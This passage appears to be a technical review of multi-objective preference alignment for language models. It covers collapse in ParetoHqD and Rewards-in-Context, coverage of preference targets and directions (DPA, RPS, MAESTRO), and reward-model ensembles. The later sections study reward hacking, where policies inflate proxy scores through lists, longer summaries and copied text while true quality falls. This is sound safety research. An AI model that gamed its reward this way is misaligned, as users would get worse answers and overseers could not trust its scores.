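| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7.0% | 56 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 41.9% | 132 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.507 | 14.0% | 514 |
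| Reinforcement learning on weighted rewards | 0.378 | 35.4% | 2,273 |

These numbers come from the 2025 preprint of the paper by Gu and colleagues, which the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published in March 2026. The first two methods had 11 sets of weights and the other two had five, so the first two had more chances to raise their hypervolume.

Gu and colleagues blame collapse on weighted sums. Two responses can have the same weighted total even if one is safe but useless and the other is useful but risky. They argue that a model trained on both learns conflicting patterns and ends up repeating itself or saying almost nothing.

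Gu and colleagues' own comparison doesn't support this well. When they chose the small training set by weighted sum and used only the first stage of training, the collapse rate was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% when they chose it by direction. Fine-tuning on the much larger dataset gave a rate of 35.7%. Training on a small set of high-scoring responses therefore seems to account for nearly all the improvement. They reply that a smaller set also contains fewer conflicts, which is possible, but they didn't test the two explanations separately.

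The argument fits Rewards-in-Context even less well, because that method labels every response with its separate scores, so the safe response and the risky one have different labels. Unsupported targets might cause some of its collapsed responses, but fine-tuning on the large dataset without any targets produced almost as many, and the published rate is an average over all 11 sets of weights. So repetitive output is poor evidence that a particular target lies outside the data.

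### Counting the responses near a target

A more direct check is to measure how many training responses have scores close to the target. Rewards-in-Context already scores every training response, so the check needs no additional data. It can either count the responses within a fixed distance of the target to get the local density, or measure the distance to the *k*-th nearest response.

The following ten responses and their standardised scores are invented.

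| Invented response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Helpfulness | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Both scores run from −2 to 2. The next table applies the three rules to some requests and gives the straight-line distance from each target to the responses.

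| Request | Rule | Target | Nearest | Third nearest | Responses within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each | Linear | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 50% each | *p* = 2 | (0.83, 0.83) | 0.46 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 50% each | *p* = ∞ | (2.00, 2.00) | 2.12 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 80% harmless | *p* = ∞ | (2.00, −0.40) | 0.51 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 100% harmless | Any | (2.00, −2.00) | 0.00 | 1.58 | 1 |

All five targets pass when each score is checked separately, but the distances show that only (2.00, 2.00) is far from every response. The user asked for the same balance in the first three rows, so this target's lack of support comes from the rule that turned the weights into targets. A developer could switch to *p* = 2 for this request and stay much closer to the data.

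The last row shows why the distance to the nearest response alone can mislead. Response A matches the target exactly, but its high harmlessness score might be a mistake, and the next two responses are more than a point away. The distance to the third-nearest response shows how few responses are near the target. To judge whether that distance is unusually large, we can measure it for each recorded response too. Nine of the ten have at least three others within 1.80, and a threshold of 1.80 flags only (2.00, 2.00).

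A reward frontier would also rule out that target, but it would miss gaps below the frontier that density can find, such as the empty area around (−2.00, −2.00).

This check's most serious weakness is probably that it ignores the prompt. Suppose thousands of responses score 1.5 on both objectives, but all of them answer questions about cooking or homework. A request for (1.5, 1.5) on a question about mixing chemicals would pass the check, even though no response to a dangerous question scored that high on both. Counting only responses to similar prompts would help, but there would be far fewer of them. Yang and colleagues mention adapting the targets to the context as future work.

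The scores also come from reward models, whose errors matter most at the extremes. If true scores and random errors are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a response that scores 4 has a true score of 2 on average. An area near the Pareto front can therefore look well covered because it contains overrated responses. Selecting the top 0.3% of a dataset, as ParetoHqD does, makes overrated responses more common in the training data. Readers can't tell from the published results how common they are, because the evaluation uses the same reward models.

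The density of responses near a target falls quickly as the number of objectives grows. Suppose 160,000 responses are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1 on each objective, and we count those within 0.1 of the target on every objective. We would find about 6,400 responses with two objectives, 1,280 with three and 51 with five. With eight, we would find less than one on average, so the density check would flag nearly every request. Allowing a larger distance raises the count, but it also includes responses with scores quite unlike those requested.

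### Targets that models miss for other reasons

A model can miss a requested target for reasons other than missing data, so a miss doesn't by itself show that the data fails to cover the target. Yang and colleagues report a possible example, in which they trained models with Rewards-in-Context on two pairs of positively correlated scores (correlations of 0.60 and 0.35). The method produced no clear front for either pair. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and followed one score while ignoring the other. But strong correlation also makes examples with one high score and one low score scarce, so this experiment can't distinguish the effect of the learned correlation from that of a lack of examples.

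Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked 16 language models, none newer than 2025, to rewrite texts. Each request specified changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas scored each attribute from 0 to 1, so a miss couldn't come from a reward model's mistake. The main test had 64 source texts with 32 requests each, in ordinary words such as "make this much more formal."

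Steering error is the distance between the requested attributes and those of the rewritten text. Its median was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Much of the error came from side effects. For example, when asked to raise reading difficulty with formality left unspecified, the model tended to make the text more formal.

Models made larger errors on requests that went against this tendency. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when asked to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal." The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern.

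Chang and colleagues tested whether models do worse with unusual texts. They chose source texts that were spread evenly over the possible combinations of attributes, then repeated the test with ordinary sampling, which favours common combinations. The results were similar, and the models did slightly worse with ordinary sampling, so their failures were not confined to rare kinds of text. This is only indirect evidence about training coverage, because the sampling changed the texts in the test and not the training data.

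Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence that the models could have done better. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote four versions and the software kept the one closest to the request, the median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt. The small model could produce better responses but rarely did. Finding them took a lot of sampling, since each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

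Training helped more. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, never both. On new requests of this kind, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. They also tested requests to change both attributes, and measured side effects as the share of the model's changes that went in an unrequested direction. Before training, this share was 0.33 when the attributes had to move in opposite directions and 0.22 when they had to move together. Afterwards it was 0.32 for both, so the gap closed mainly because side effects got worse on the easier requests, where the attributes moved together. However, the measure favored the untrained model, which sometimes copied the text unchanged and so produced no side effects.

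A model given target scores may also miss them because it misinterprets the numbers. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that this limits Rewards-in-Context, because language models often handle small numerical differences badly. Their method replaces the scores with a single marker for one of a fixed set of preference profiles, and the model learns from examples what each marker means. If they are right, a model given scores might treat targets of 1.2 and 1.6 alike even when the training data contain thousands of responses near both.

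## Unusual preference directions: substituting nearby requests or training on more of them

A request can also be a direction, which specifies how to trade one quality against another without setting target scores. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses directions partly to avoid target scores that can't be reached. For example, it may be impossible to write a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with very high helpfulness and very low verbosity. But one of the possible responses always scores highest in a given direction, so a direction can always be satisfied, although the model may have had no training on it.

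### A request as an angle

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) represents a request as a point on the unit circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where cos θ is the weight on helpfulness and sin θ is the weight on verbosity. At 0°, only helpfulness counts. At −45°, the weights are 0.71 and −0.71, so the model should answer well in few words. At 45°, both weights are 0.71, so a longer answer scores higher even if it is no more helpful. Unlike the weight vectors used so far, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

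Suppose one response scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, and a shorter one scores 60 and 30. The first ranks higher at 0° (70 to 60), but the shorter one ranks higher at −45° (21.2 to 7.1).

The scores come from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on two datasets, one with human ratings (HelpSteer) and one with ratings by GPT-4 (UltraFeedback). They trained the language model in four rounds. In the first, a separate model that accepts target scores wrote 80 responses to each prompt, aimed at various combinations of scores. In each later round, the researchers drew five directions for every prompt, and the language model from the previous round wrote 16 responses for each direction. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on the response that scored highest in each direction, with the direction written into the prompt.

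Wang and colleagues drew the training directions uniformly between −45° and 0°. Helpfulness and verbosity scores are positively correlated, so a model trained for helpfulness already writes longer answers, and they saw no need to reward length as well. Their description of the evaluation gives the end of the range as 45°, but this is almost certainly missing a minus sign. An example elsewhere in the paper uses the weights 0.8 and −0.6, and Wang's model card for the released model uses an angle of −15°. The card names a different starting model from the paper, so the released version may come from a separate training run.

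The sign of the training angles matters because a later study tested this model at eight angles from 10° to 45°. All eight lay outside the trained range if training used −45° to 0°, but none did if it used 0° to 45°.

### Defining the preference coverage gap

Mao and colleagues, who carried out that study, define the preference coverage gap as

$$\text{Gap} = \mathcal{V}_{\text{user}} \setminus \mathcal{N}_{\epsilon}(\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}})$$

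Here 𝒱_user is the set of all possible directions, 𝒱_train is the set used in training, and 𝒩_ε expands the training set to include every direction within ε of a training direction. A request is in the gap if it is more than ε from every training direction. With DPA's training range and an ε of 10°, the covered directions run from −55° to 10°, and the gap is the other 295° of the circle. The size of the gap is not very informative, because much of it consists of requests for unhelpful answers.

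Under this definition, testing whether a request is unsupported takes little computation, since a developer only has to measure the angle between the request and the nearest training direction. Choosing ε is harder, because the definition doesn't specify how far from the training directions a model's responses start to get worse.

Mao and colleagues' method, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), doesn't use this test. It handles every request the same way, whether or not the request is in the gap.

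### Asking for five nearby directions

RPS works in three steps:

1. Choose five directions within 30° of the requested one.
2. Have the model write one response for each.
3. Score all five in the requested direction and return the best.

Mao and colleagues compare this with a baseline in which the model writes five responses for the requested direction and the software picks the best by the same score. Both methods take about five times as much computation as writing a single response, so they differ only in whether the directions vary.

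RPS therefore writes responses for nearby requests, then uses the original request to choose which one the user gets. Without its adapter, the robot planner MODULI instead returned the behaviour for the nearest covered preference.

The argument for RPS is that the model handles nearby, more familiar directions better, so a response to one of them may satisfy the original request better than a direct attempt would. But if DPA's training stopped at 0°, every direction within 30° of a 45° request is outside the training range. RPS could choose directions anywhere from 15°, the closest to that range, to 75°, which is farther from it than the request itself. The published procedure limits only how far the directions are from the request and doesn't check whether they are closer to the training range.

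### Win rates at different angles

Mao and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models: Wang's released DPA model, Zephyr (trained with DPO) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (trained by supervised fine-tuning). The prompts came from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2. GPT-4o-mini was given the requested weights and judged whether the RPS or the baseline response matched them better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the judging with the same instructions.

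The table shows how often each judge preferred RPS for the DPA model, in per cent. At 50%, neither method has an advantage.

| Angle | UltraFeedback, GPT | UltraFeedback, Claude | HelpSteer, GPT | HelpSteer, Claude | HelpSteer2, GPT | HelpSteer2, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 55.1 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 50.7 |
| 20° | 53.4 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| 30° | 59.3 | 51.3 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 61.3 | 52.0 |
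| 40° | 64.9 | 55.0 | 62.8 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 59.7 |
| 45° | 69.1 | 57.6 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 68.8 | 60.9 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advantage of RPS grew on all three datasets as requests moved away from the training range. Mao and colleagues say the second judge closely tracked these trends, but that judge gave RPS a much smaller advantage at 45°. On HelpSteer, its preference for RPS fell from 58.9% at 20° to 52.2% at 45°, where RPS should have its largest gain if the argument for it is right.

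RPS helped Zephyr only slightly; its win rate with GPT-4o-mini stayed between 51.5% and 54.5%. With the supervised model, RPS won about 52% of comparisons on UltraFeedback at every angle, but on HelpSteer2 its win rate rose from 52.1% at 10° to 94.3% at 45°.

Mao and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, with three workers voting on each pair. At 45°, the workers preferred RPS 72.1% of the time for the DPA model, 85.5% for the supervised model and 50.4% for Zephyr. At 20°, they preferred it only 50.6% of the time for the DPA model. If the workers judged all 518 prompts, the 50.4% and 50.6% rates are indistinguishable from chance.

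The workers' results support RPS at 45° for two of the models, but the workers were judging a slightly different request. Their instructions defined verbosity as appropriate length, which excludes answers that are "unnecessarily long or repetitive", whereas the 45° request rewards length itself. A worker could therefore prefer an RPS response for its more sensible length, even if the user had asked for more words.

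### Other explanations for the gains

A win rate compares two methods, so it can't show that the baseline got worse in absolute terms. Mao and colleagues read the win rate's rise from 53.4% at 20° to 69.1% at 45° as evidence that the model degrades on unfamiliar requests. The same rise would occur if the baseline stayed equally good and RPS improved.

Their explanation also doesn't fit the largest gain. Zephyr and the supervised model never trained on directions, so they have no training range for a request to fall outside. For them, each direction is an instruction in the prompt. Mao and colleagues suggest that the supervised model benefits most because it lacks this training, but that doesn't explain its win rate of about 52% on UltraFeedback.

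Greater variety among the five responses could produce the gains instead. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If responses to the requested direction have a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the best of five averages 55.8. If responses to the nearby directions have a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 8, the best of five averages 58.3, so RPS would score higher even though the typical response to a nearby direction is worse.

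At 45°, some nearby directions may put more weight on verbosity than the user did. In one published example, a user requested synonyms of "beautiful" with equal weights on helpfulness and verbosity. The baseline listed ten, RPS listed 50, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the RPS response. If the winning responses mostly came from angles above 45°, RPS would be succeeding by moving further from the training range. Counting how often each nearby direction produced the winning response would help show whether this is happening.

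A more direct test is to have the model write one response for the requested direction and one for each neighbour, score them all in the requested direction, and compare the averages over many prompts. If the model scores higher when asked for a neighbour, its training on the requested direction was probably inadequate. A developer could run this test before release and flag the directions that fail. The test needs no new annotations, but any errors in the reward model will affect the results. Models trained with a KL penalty could also fail for a harmless reason, since they give up some score to stay near the reference policy.

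### Gaps in the proof

Mao and colleagues give a proof that the best of the five RPS responses has a higher expected score than the best of the baseline's five. In the main text, they assume that responses to nearby directions have higher average scores than baseline responses. From this they conclude first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that a response to a nearby direction is at least as likely as a baseline response to exceed any given score, but a higher average doesn't imply this. In the earlier example, if the nearby responses had a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of five would average only 53.3, below the baseline's 55.8.

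The appendix avoids this step by assuming stochastic dominance from the start. But it scores each response along the direction it was written for, and scores along different directions aren't comparable. Suppose the user asks for 10° and RPS uses neighbours at about 40°. Responses written for 10° all score 60 on helpfulness and 50 on verbosity, while those written for 40° all score 55 and 50.

| Response written for | Score at 10° | Score at 40° |
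|---|---|---|
| 10° | 67.8 | 78.1 |
| 40° | 62.8 | 74.3 |

The appendix compares 74.3 with 67.8, and by that comparison its assumption holds. But in the requested direction, the neighbours' responses score 62.8 and RPS does worse than the baseline. The responses written for 10° are better in both directions.

A second assumption in the appendix limits how much a response's score can change when the direction changes, but with scores from 0 to 100 on both objectives, the limit for a 30° change is about 73 points. The proof doesn't subtract this error from the result, and doing so would leave almost nothing of the guarantee. Mao and colleagues measured the effect of smaller changes and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between scores before and after a 10° rotation. (The main text gives about 0.98 to 0.99 for rotations of 5° and 10° together.) A high correlation means that responses keep roughly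 the same order, but their scores can still all rise or fall together.

### Problems with the reported method and figures

The software may have used the wrong score to choose the final responses. Mao and colleagues say they used the reward model's first output for helpfulness and its sixth for verbosity. But according to the model card from RLHFlow, which released the reward model, verbosity is the fifth output and the sixth is an overall quality rating from UltraFeedback. If the code matches Mao and colleagues' description, both methods chose between responses using two measures of quality, and the request for length affected only the prompts. The judges still saw the correct weights, so the win rates would be valid, but for a different selection rule from the one intended.

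Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The supervised model's average win rate on HelpSteer2 is 67.3% in the text and 65.4% in a summary table, while the eight detailed results average 68.0%. The 67.3% may come from a test of different settings, where the same figure is an average over a set of directions starting at 20°.

That test shows how much the result depends on the 30° limit. The supervised model's average win rate was 67.3% at 30°, 55.7% at 20° and 55.9% at 40°. Zephyr's was 48.5% at 20°, slightly worse than the baseline. Mao and colleagues chose 30° after pilot tests, which a developer with another model would probably have to repeat.

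### Training on the weights served worst

A simpler remedy for DPA is to draw training directions from −45° to 45°, which would cover every angle that Mao and colleagues tested. The gap at positive angles exists because Wang and colleagues chose not to train on them. Each training round took about 60 GPU hours, but training is done once, whereas RPS has to generate five responses for every request.

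Covering the whole range of weights may still not be enough. Lee and colleagues compared training distributions, and the one that favoured balanced weights collapsed the front for humour against helpfulness, even though it could produce any weighting. If training had used each of HH-RLHF's 161,000 prompts once, about 140 of them would have had more than 90% of the weight on the first objective, and even a request for 100% would probably be within about four percentage points of a trained weight. With an ε of five points, the coverage gap would be empty, because its definition ignores how often training used each weight.

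None of the fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried suited both this pair and the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness. They cite an earlier method by Gupta and colleagues whose best distribution also differed between tasks.

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over numbers that sum to one, with one parameter α*_i* for each objective. With two objectives, equal parameters above 1 favour balanced weights and equal parameters below 1 favour the extremes. MAESTRO starts with every parameter at 1, which makes all weights equally likely, and then repeats two steps.

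In the first step, the software draws eight prompts and eight weight vectors, the policy writes a response to each, and reward models score them. The software then changes each parameter as follows:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - b)\Big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi\big(\textstyle\sum_k \alpha_k\big)\Big)$$

*R_j* is the weighted score of response *j*, *b* is the average of the eight scores, η is the learning rate, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The second bracket measures how much raising α*_i* would increase the probability of drawing that weight vector. If a response scores below average, the update makes similar weights more likely. In the second step, the policy trains on 64 prompts using weights drawn from the new distribution.

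Suppose both parameters are 1, and a single response with 90% of the weight on harmlessness scores 0.2 below average. The second bracket is 0.89 for harmlessness and −1.30 for helpfulness. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change to 1.018 and 0.974, and the average weight on harmlessness rises from 50% to 51.1%. The change is small, but if the policy keeps scoring poorly at high harmlessness weights, training will use those weights increasingly often.

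To compute *R_j*, the software converts each objective's raw scores into smoothed ranks among the eight responses before weighting them, so that an objective with a wider range of scores doesn't dominate the update.

A low score doesn't always mean that the policy needs more training at those weights. In the earlier example about mixing cleaning products, the best response scores 0.78 at either 80% or 20% harmlessness, but only 0.70 at equal weights. A policy that always gave the best response would still score lowest at equal weights, so MAESTRO would sample balanced weights more often even though the policy couldn't improve there. Using ranks doesn't remove this problem, because a balanced response still tends to rank in the middle on both objectives. The shortfall from the best achievable score would be a better guide, but measuring it requires knowing that score for every weight vector.

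### How well MAESTRO works

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with methods that spread their training differently. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train a few separate models and average their parameters to fit each request. Panacea trains one model on a fixed distribution of weights. The table shows each method's lowest weighted score on 11 evenly spaced requests, averaged over five runs. The first two score columns use BeaverTails prompts, and the third uses summaries of Reddit posts. Scores are comparable only within a column.

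| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summary | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 20.1 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 requested trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO's front was at least as good as the one from those models.

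MAESTRO clearly did best on both assistant tasks, but on summarisation three of the four other methods had a higher minimum score. MAESTRO's hypervolume on summarisation was 1.478, against 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. Lee and colleagues point out that the two summarisation reward models score responses almost independently, so there is little trade-off for any method to learn.

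These comparisons change the whole training method, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the weights. A better test kept MAESTRO's training but replaced its changing distribution of weights with each of three fixed ones. For harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO reached about the same range as the best fixed distribution and made somewhat better trade-offs within it. The improvement was much larger for humour against helpfulness. This supports adapting the distribution to the objectives, although most of MAESTRO's lead over other methods on the first pair probably comes from other parts of its training.

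Lee and colleagues also took a policy trained on one of these pairs and gave it prompts for the other. Its responses covered a range of scores four to five times as wide as the untrained base model's on the same prompts. The policy had therefore learned something about following numerical weights that applied beyond the two objectives it was trained on.

Training on a wider range of weights may make a model follow them less closely. Lee and colleagues cite another team's study in which a model given weights in its prompt followed them better when training used a narrower range. A developer who expects only moderate requests might reasonably leave extreme weights out of training.

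### What MAESTRO needs besides the dataset

MAESTRO can't learn from recorded responses alone, because it has to measure how the current policy responds to each weight vector. Every update uses newly generated responses, which frozen reward models score. A developer with only offline preference data could train reward models on those data and then use MAESTRO, but the scores would add no new human judgements.

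In the BeaverTails experiments, for example, Lee and colleagues used the dataset's prompts but not its human judgements. The harmlessness and helpfulness scores came from reward models trained on HH-RLHF, so the policy could be trained on every balance of the two with BeaverTails prompts without learning anything from the BeaverTails annotators.

The reward models may be wrong about the responses that some weights call for. If so, more training on those weights would reinforce the mistake. To check, Lee and colleagues rescored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed. This suggests that MAESTRO did more than exploit errors in its own reward models, but the second set could share some of those errors. A related method, which chooses worst-case weights as the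 model writes and leaves the policy unchanged, also relies on learned value estimates.

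## Disagreement among reward models as a warning signal

Lee and colleagues checked MAESTRO with reward models that weren't used to train it. A developer can apply the same idea by scoring each response with several reward models and treating disagreement as a warning that the annotations don't determine how good the response is. This catches some errors but misses any that all the models share.

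### Rising scores and falling quality

Reward overoptimisation happens when training keeps raising a reward model's score while the quality that the score should measure gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, 90% of which they used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

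For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the initial policy, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more responses lowers the gold score, although the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it held when they tried 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with log *d* replacing *d* inside the bracket fitted well.

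Larger proxies and more comparisons (for example, four times as many) both reduced the problem, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how much optimisation a given set of annotations will support.

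Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. If errors are independent of true quality and both follow normal distributions, choosing responses with higher proxy scores still raises true quality, but more slowly than the scores suggest. The fall must come from another kind of error, such as error that grows as responses become less like the annotated ones.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods well.

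### Scoring with an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. The members usually learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds. Where the comparisons determine the score, the members should agree, and where they don't, each member may extrapolate differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the members' scores:

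- the mean
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation

The table applies these rules to invented scores from five members, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unusual | 2.6, 0.4, 1.9, 0.0, 1.6 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

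The mean ranks the unusual response first, but the two cautious rules rank the familiar one first. With λ = 0.1, the unusual response would score 1.21 and rank first again, so the penalty changes the ranking only if λ is large enough.

These calculations assume that the members' scores share a zero point, but comparisons don't determine one. Suppose one member gives two responses scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 11 and 12. The members agree about which response is better and by how much, but the variance of each response's score is 25. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Another solution is to measure disagreement about the difference in score between a response and a reference response to the same prompt, as the linear calculation did.

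### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design with open-source models and data. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had at most 1.3 billion. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members.

Best-of-N sampling showed no overoptimisation under either cautious rule, even with 12,500 candidates, but optimising the ensemble's mean reward did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score in the main test by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy labels.

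In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, removing overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

They also tracked the disagreement. With clean labels, the variance between members almost tripled during training on the mean score, as the policy moved away from the training data. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew 2.5 times when training on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. A threshold for raising a warning would therefore have to depend on how noisy the labels are.

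Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human annotations. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 for each size and task.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. So similar accuracy on annotated comparisons doesn't mean reward models will agree about responses chosen for their high scores.

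The best ensembles had members with different pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean score to choose summaries, the ones these ensembles chose beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in fine-tuning. Such ensembles take much less compute to train but are less varied.

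Even in the varied ensembles, every member gave high scores to five behaviors that policies developed during reinforcement learning, so agreement among the members was not evidence of quality. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of the annotated responses were lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's responses. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

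The results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because the teams evaluated them differently. A gold reward model that favours lists won't penalise them. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar effect with two automatic evaluators. A large reward model trained on the same annotations as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than a general language model not trained on them.

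### Errors that every member shares

Suppose the error of each reward model in an ensemble has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1.0 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread between models estimates only the individual part, 0.5. The average of five models has a standard error of 1.02, about twice that spread, and using 50 models reduces it only to 1.00.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement as informative about each judge's own errors but not about errors the judges share. It also cites an earlier test in which Gleave and Irving found that labelling the most disputed responses improved a reward model no faster than labelling random ones. This result counts against disagreement as a guide to missing data, since new labels should help most where data is lacking. Eisenstein and colleagues mention that the ensemble members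 shared a pretrained model, which may explain the result.

Ensembles that need less computation share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests three small scoring heads on one network and finds that they also reduce overoptimisation, with much less computation than three complete reward models. But all three heads use the same internal representation, so if it doesn't record whether a safety warning is true, they can't disagree about that. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adjustments throughout the network did better against reward hacking than members with separate heads.

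*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests an ensemble of five models that predict a robot's movements and share 89% of their parameters. The spread of their predictions can't express any uncertainty that the shared parameters don't already carry. Independent models seemed to do better, but when both versions had the same capacity, the improvement was too small for the experiment to confirm.

The main results from 2023 therefore still stand. Ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, and they work best when their members differ before reward training. Agreement among members is weak evidence that a response is good.

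### Bayesian reward models and distance from the data

A Bayesian reward model has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single best value for each. The usual shortcut, the Laplace approximation, is to train one model and then estimate how far its parameters could move before it fitted the comparisons noticeably worse. When only the last layer's parameters are treated as uncertain, this is close to the covariance calculation for linear rewards, so the uncertainty can grow with distance from the data even if separately trained models would all extrapolate in the same way.

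Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the reward models in an ensemble can disagree too little about responses far from the training data. They recommend methods that explicitly represent a response's distance from that data. But they warn that the uncertainty these methods calculate reflects only the limited number of comparisons, not what the pretrained representation leaves out.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ensemble and Bayesian methods on the same terms. Each method gives a response a score and a margin of uncertainty, and a ranking counts as confident if the two responses' ranges don't overlap. Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 with margins of 0.3 give ranges of 0.7 to 1.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, which overlap, so that ranking is not confident. A good method makes many confident rankings that are right and few that are wrong. The model's size and starting point had the largest effect, and *RewardUQ*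 recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

That recommendation could conflict with the advice to vary the members' pretraining. If every member starts from the same well-tuned reward model, they may all rank annotated comparisons more accurately but still inherit the same bias toward lists. *RewardUQ*'s measures use annotated comparisons, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found such habits in the outputs of trained policies.

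A developer also has to measure distance from the data for the policy as a whole. Because 8% of the annotated responses were lists, a check of one response at a time would probably pass any single list. The warning sign is that half of the policy's responses are lists. A developer can detect this by comparing average features, such as length and format, between the policy's responses and the annotated ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found their five habits by looking for such differences by hand, and this method could still miss a feature that nobody thinks to measure.

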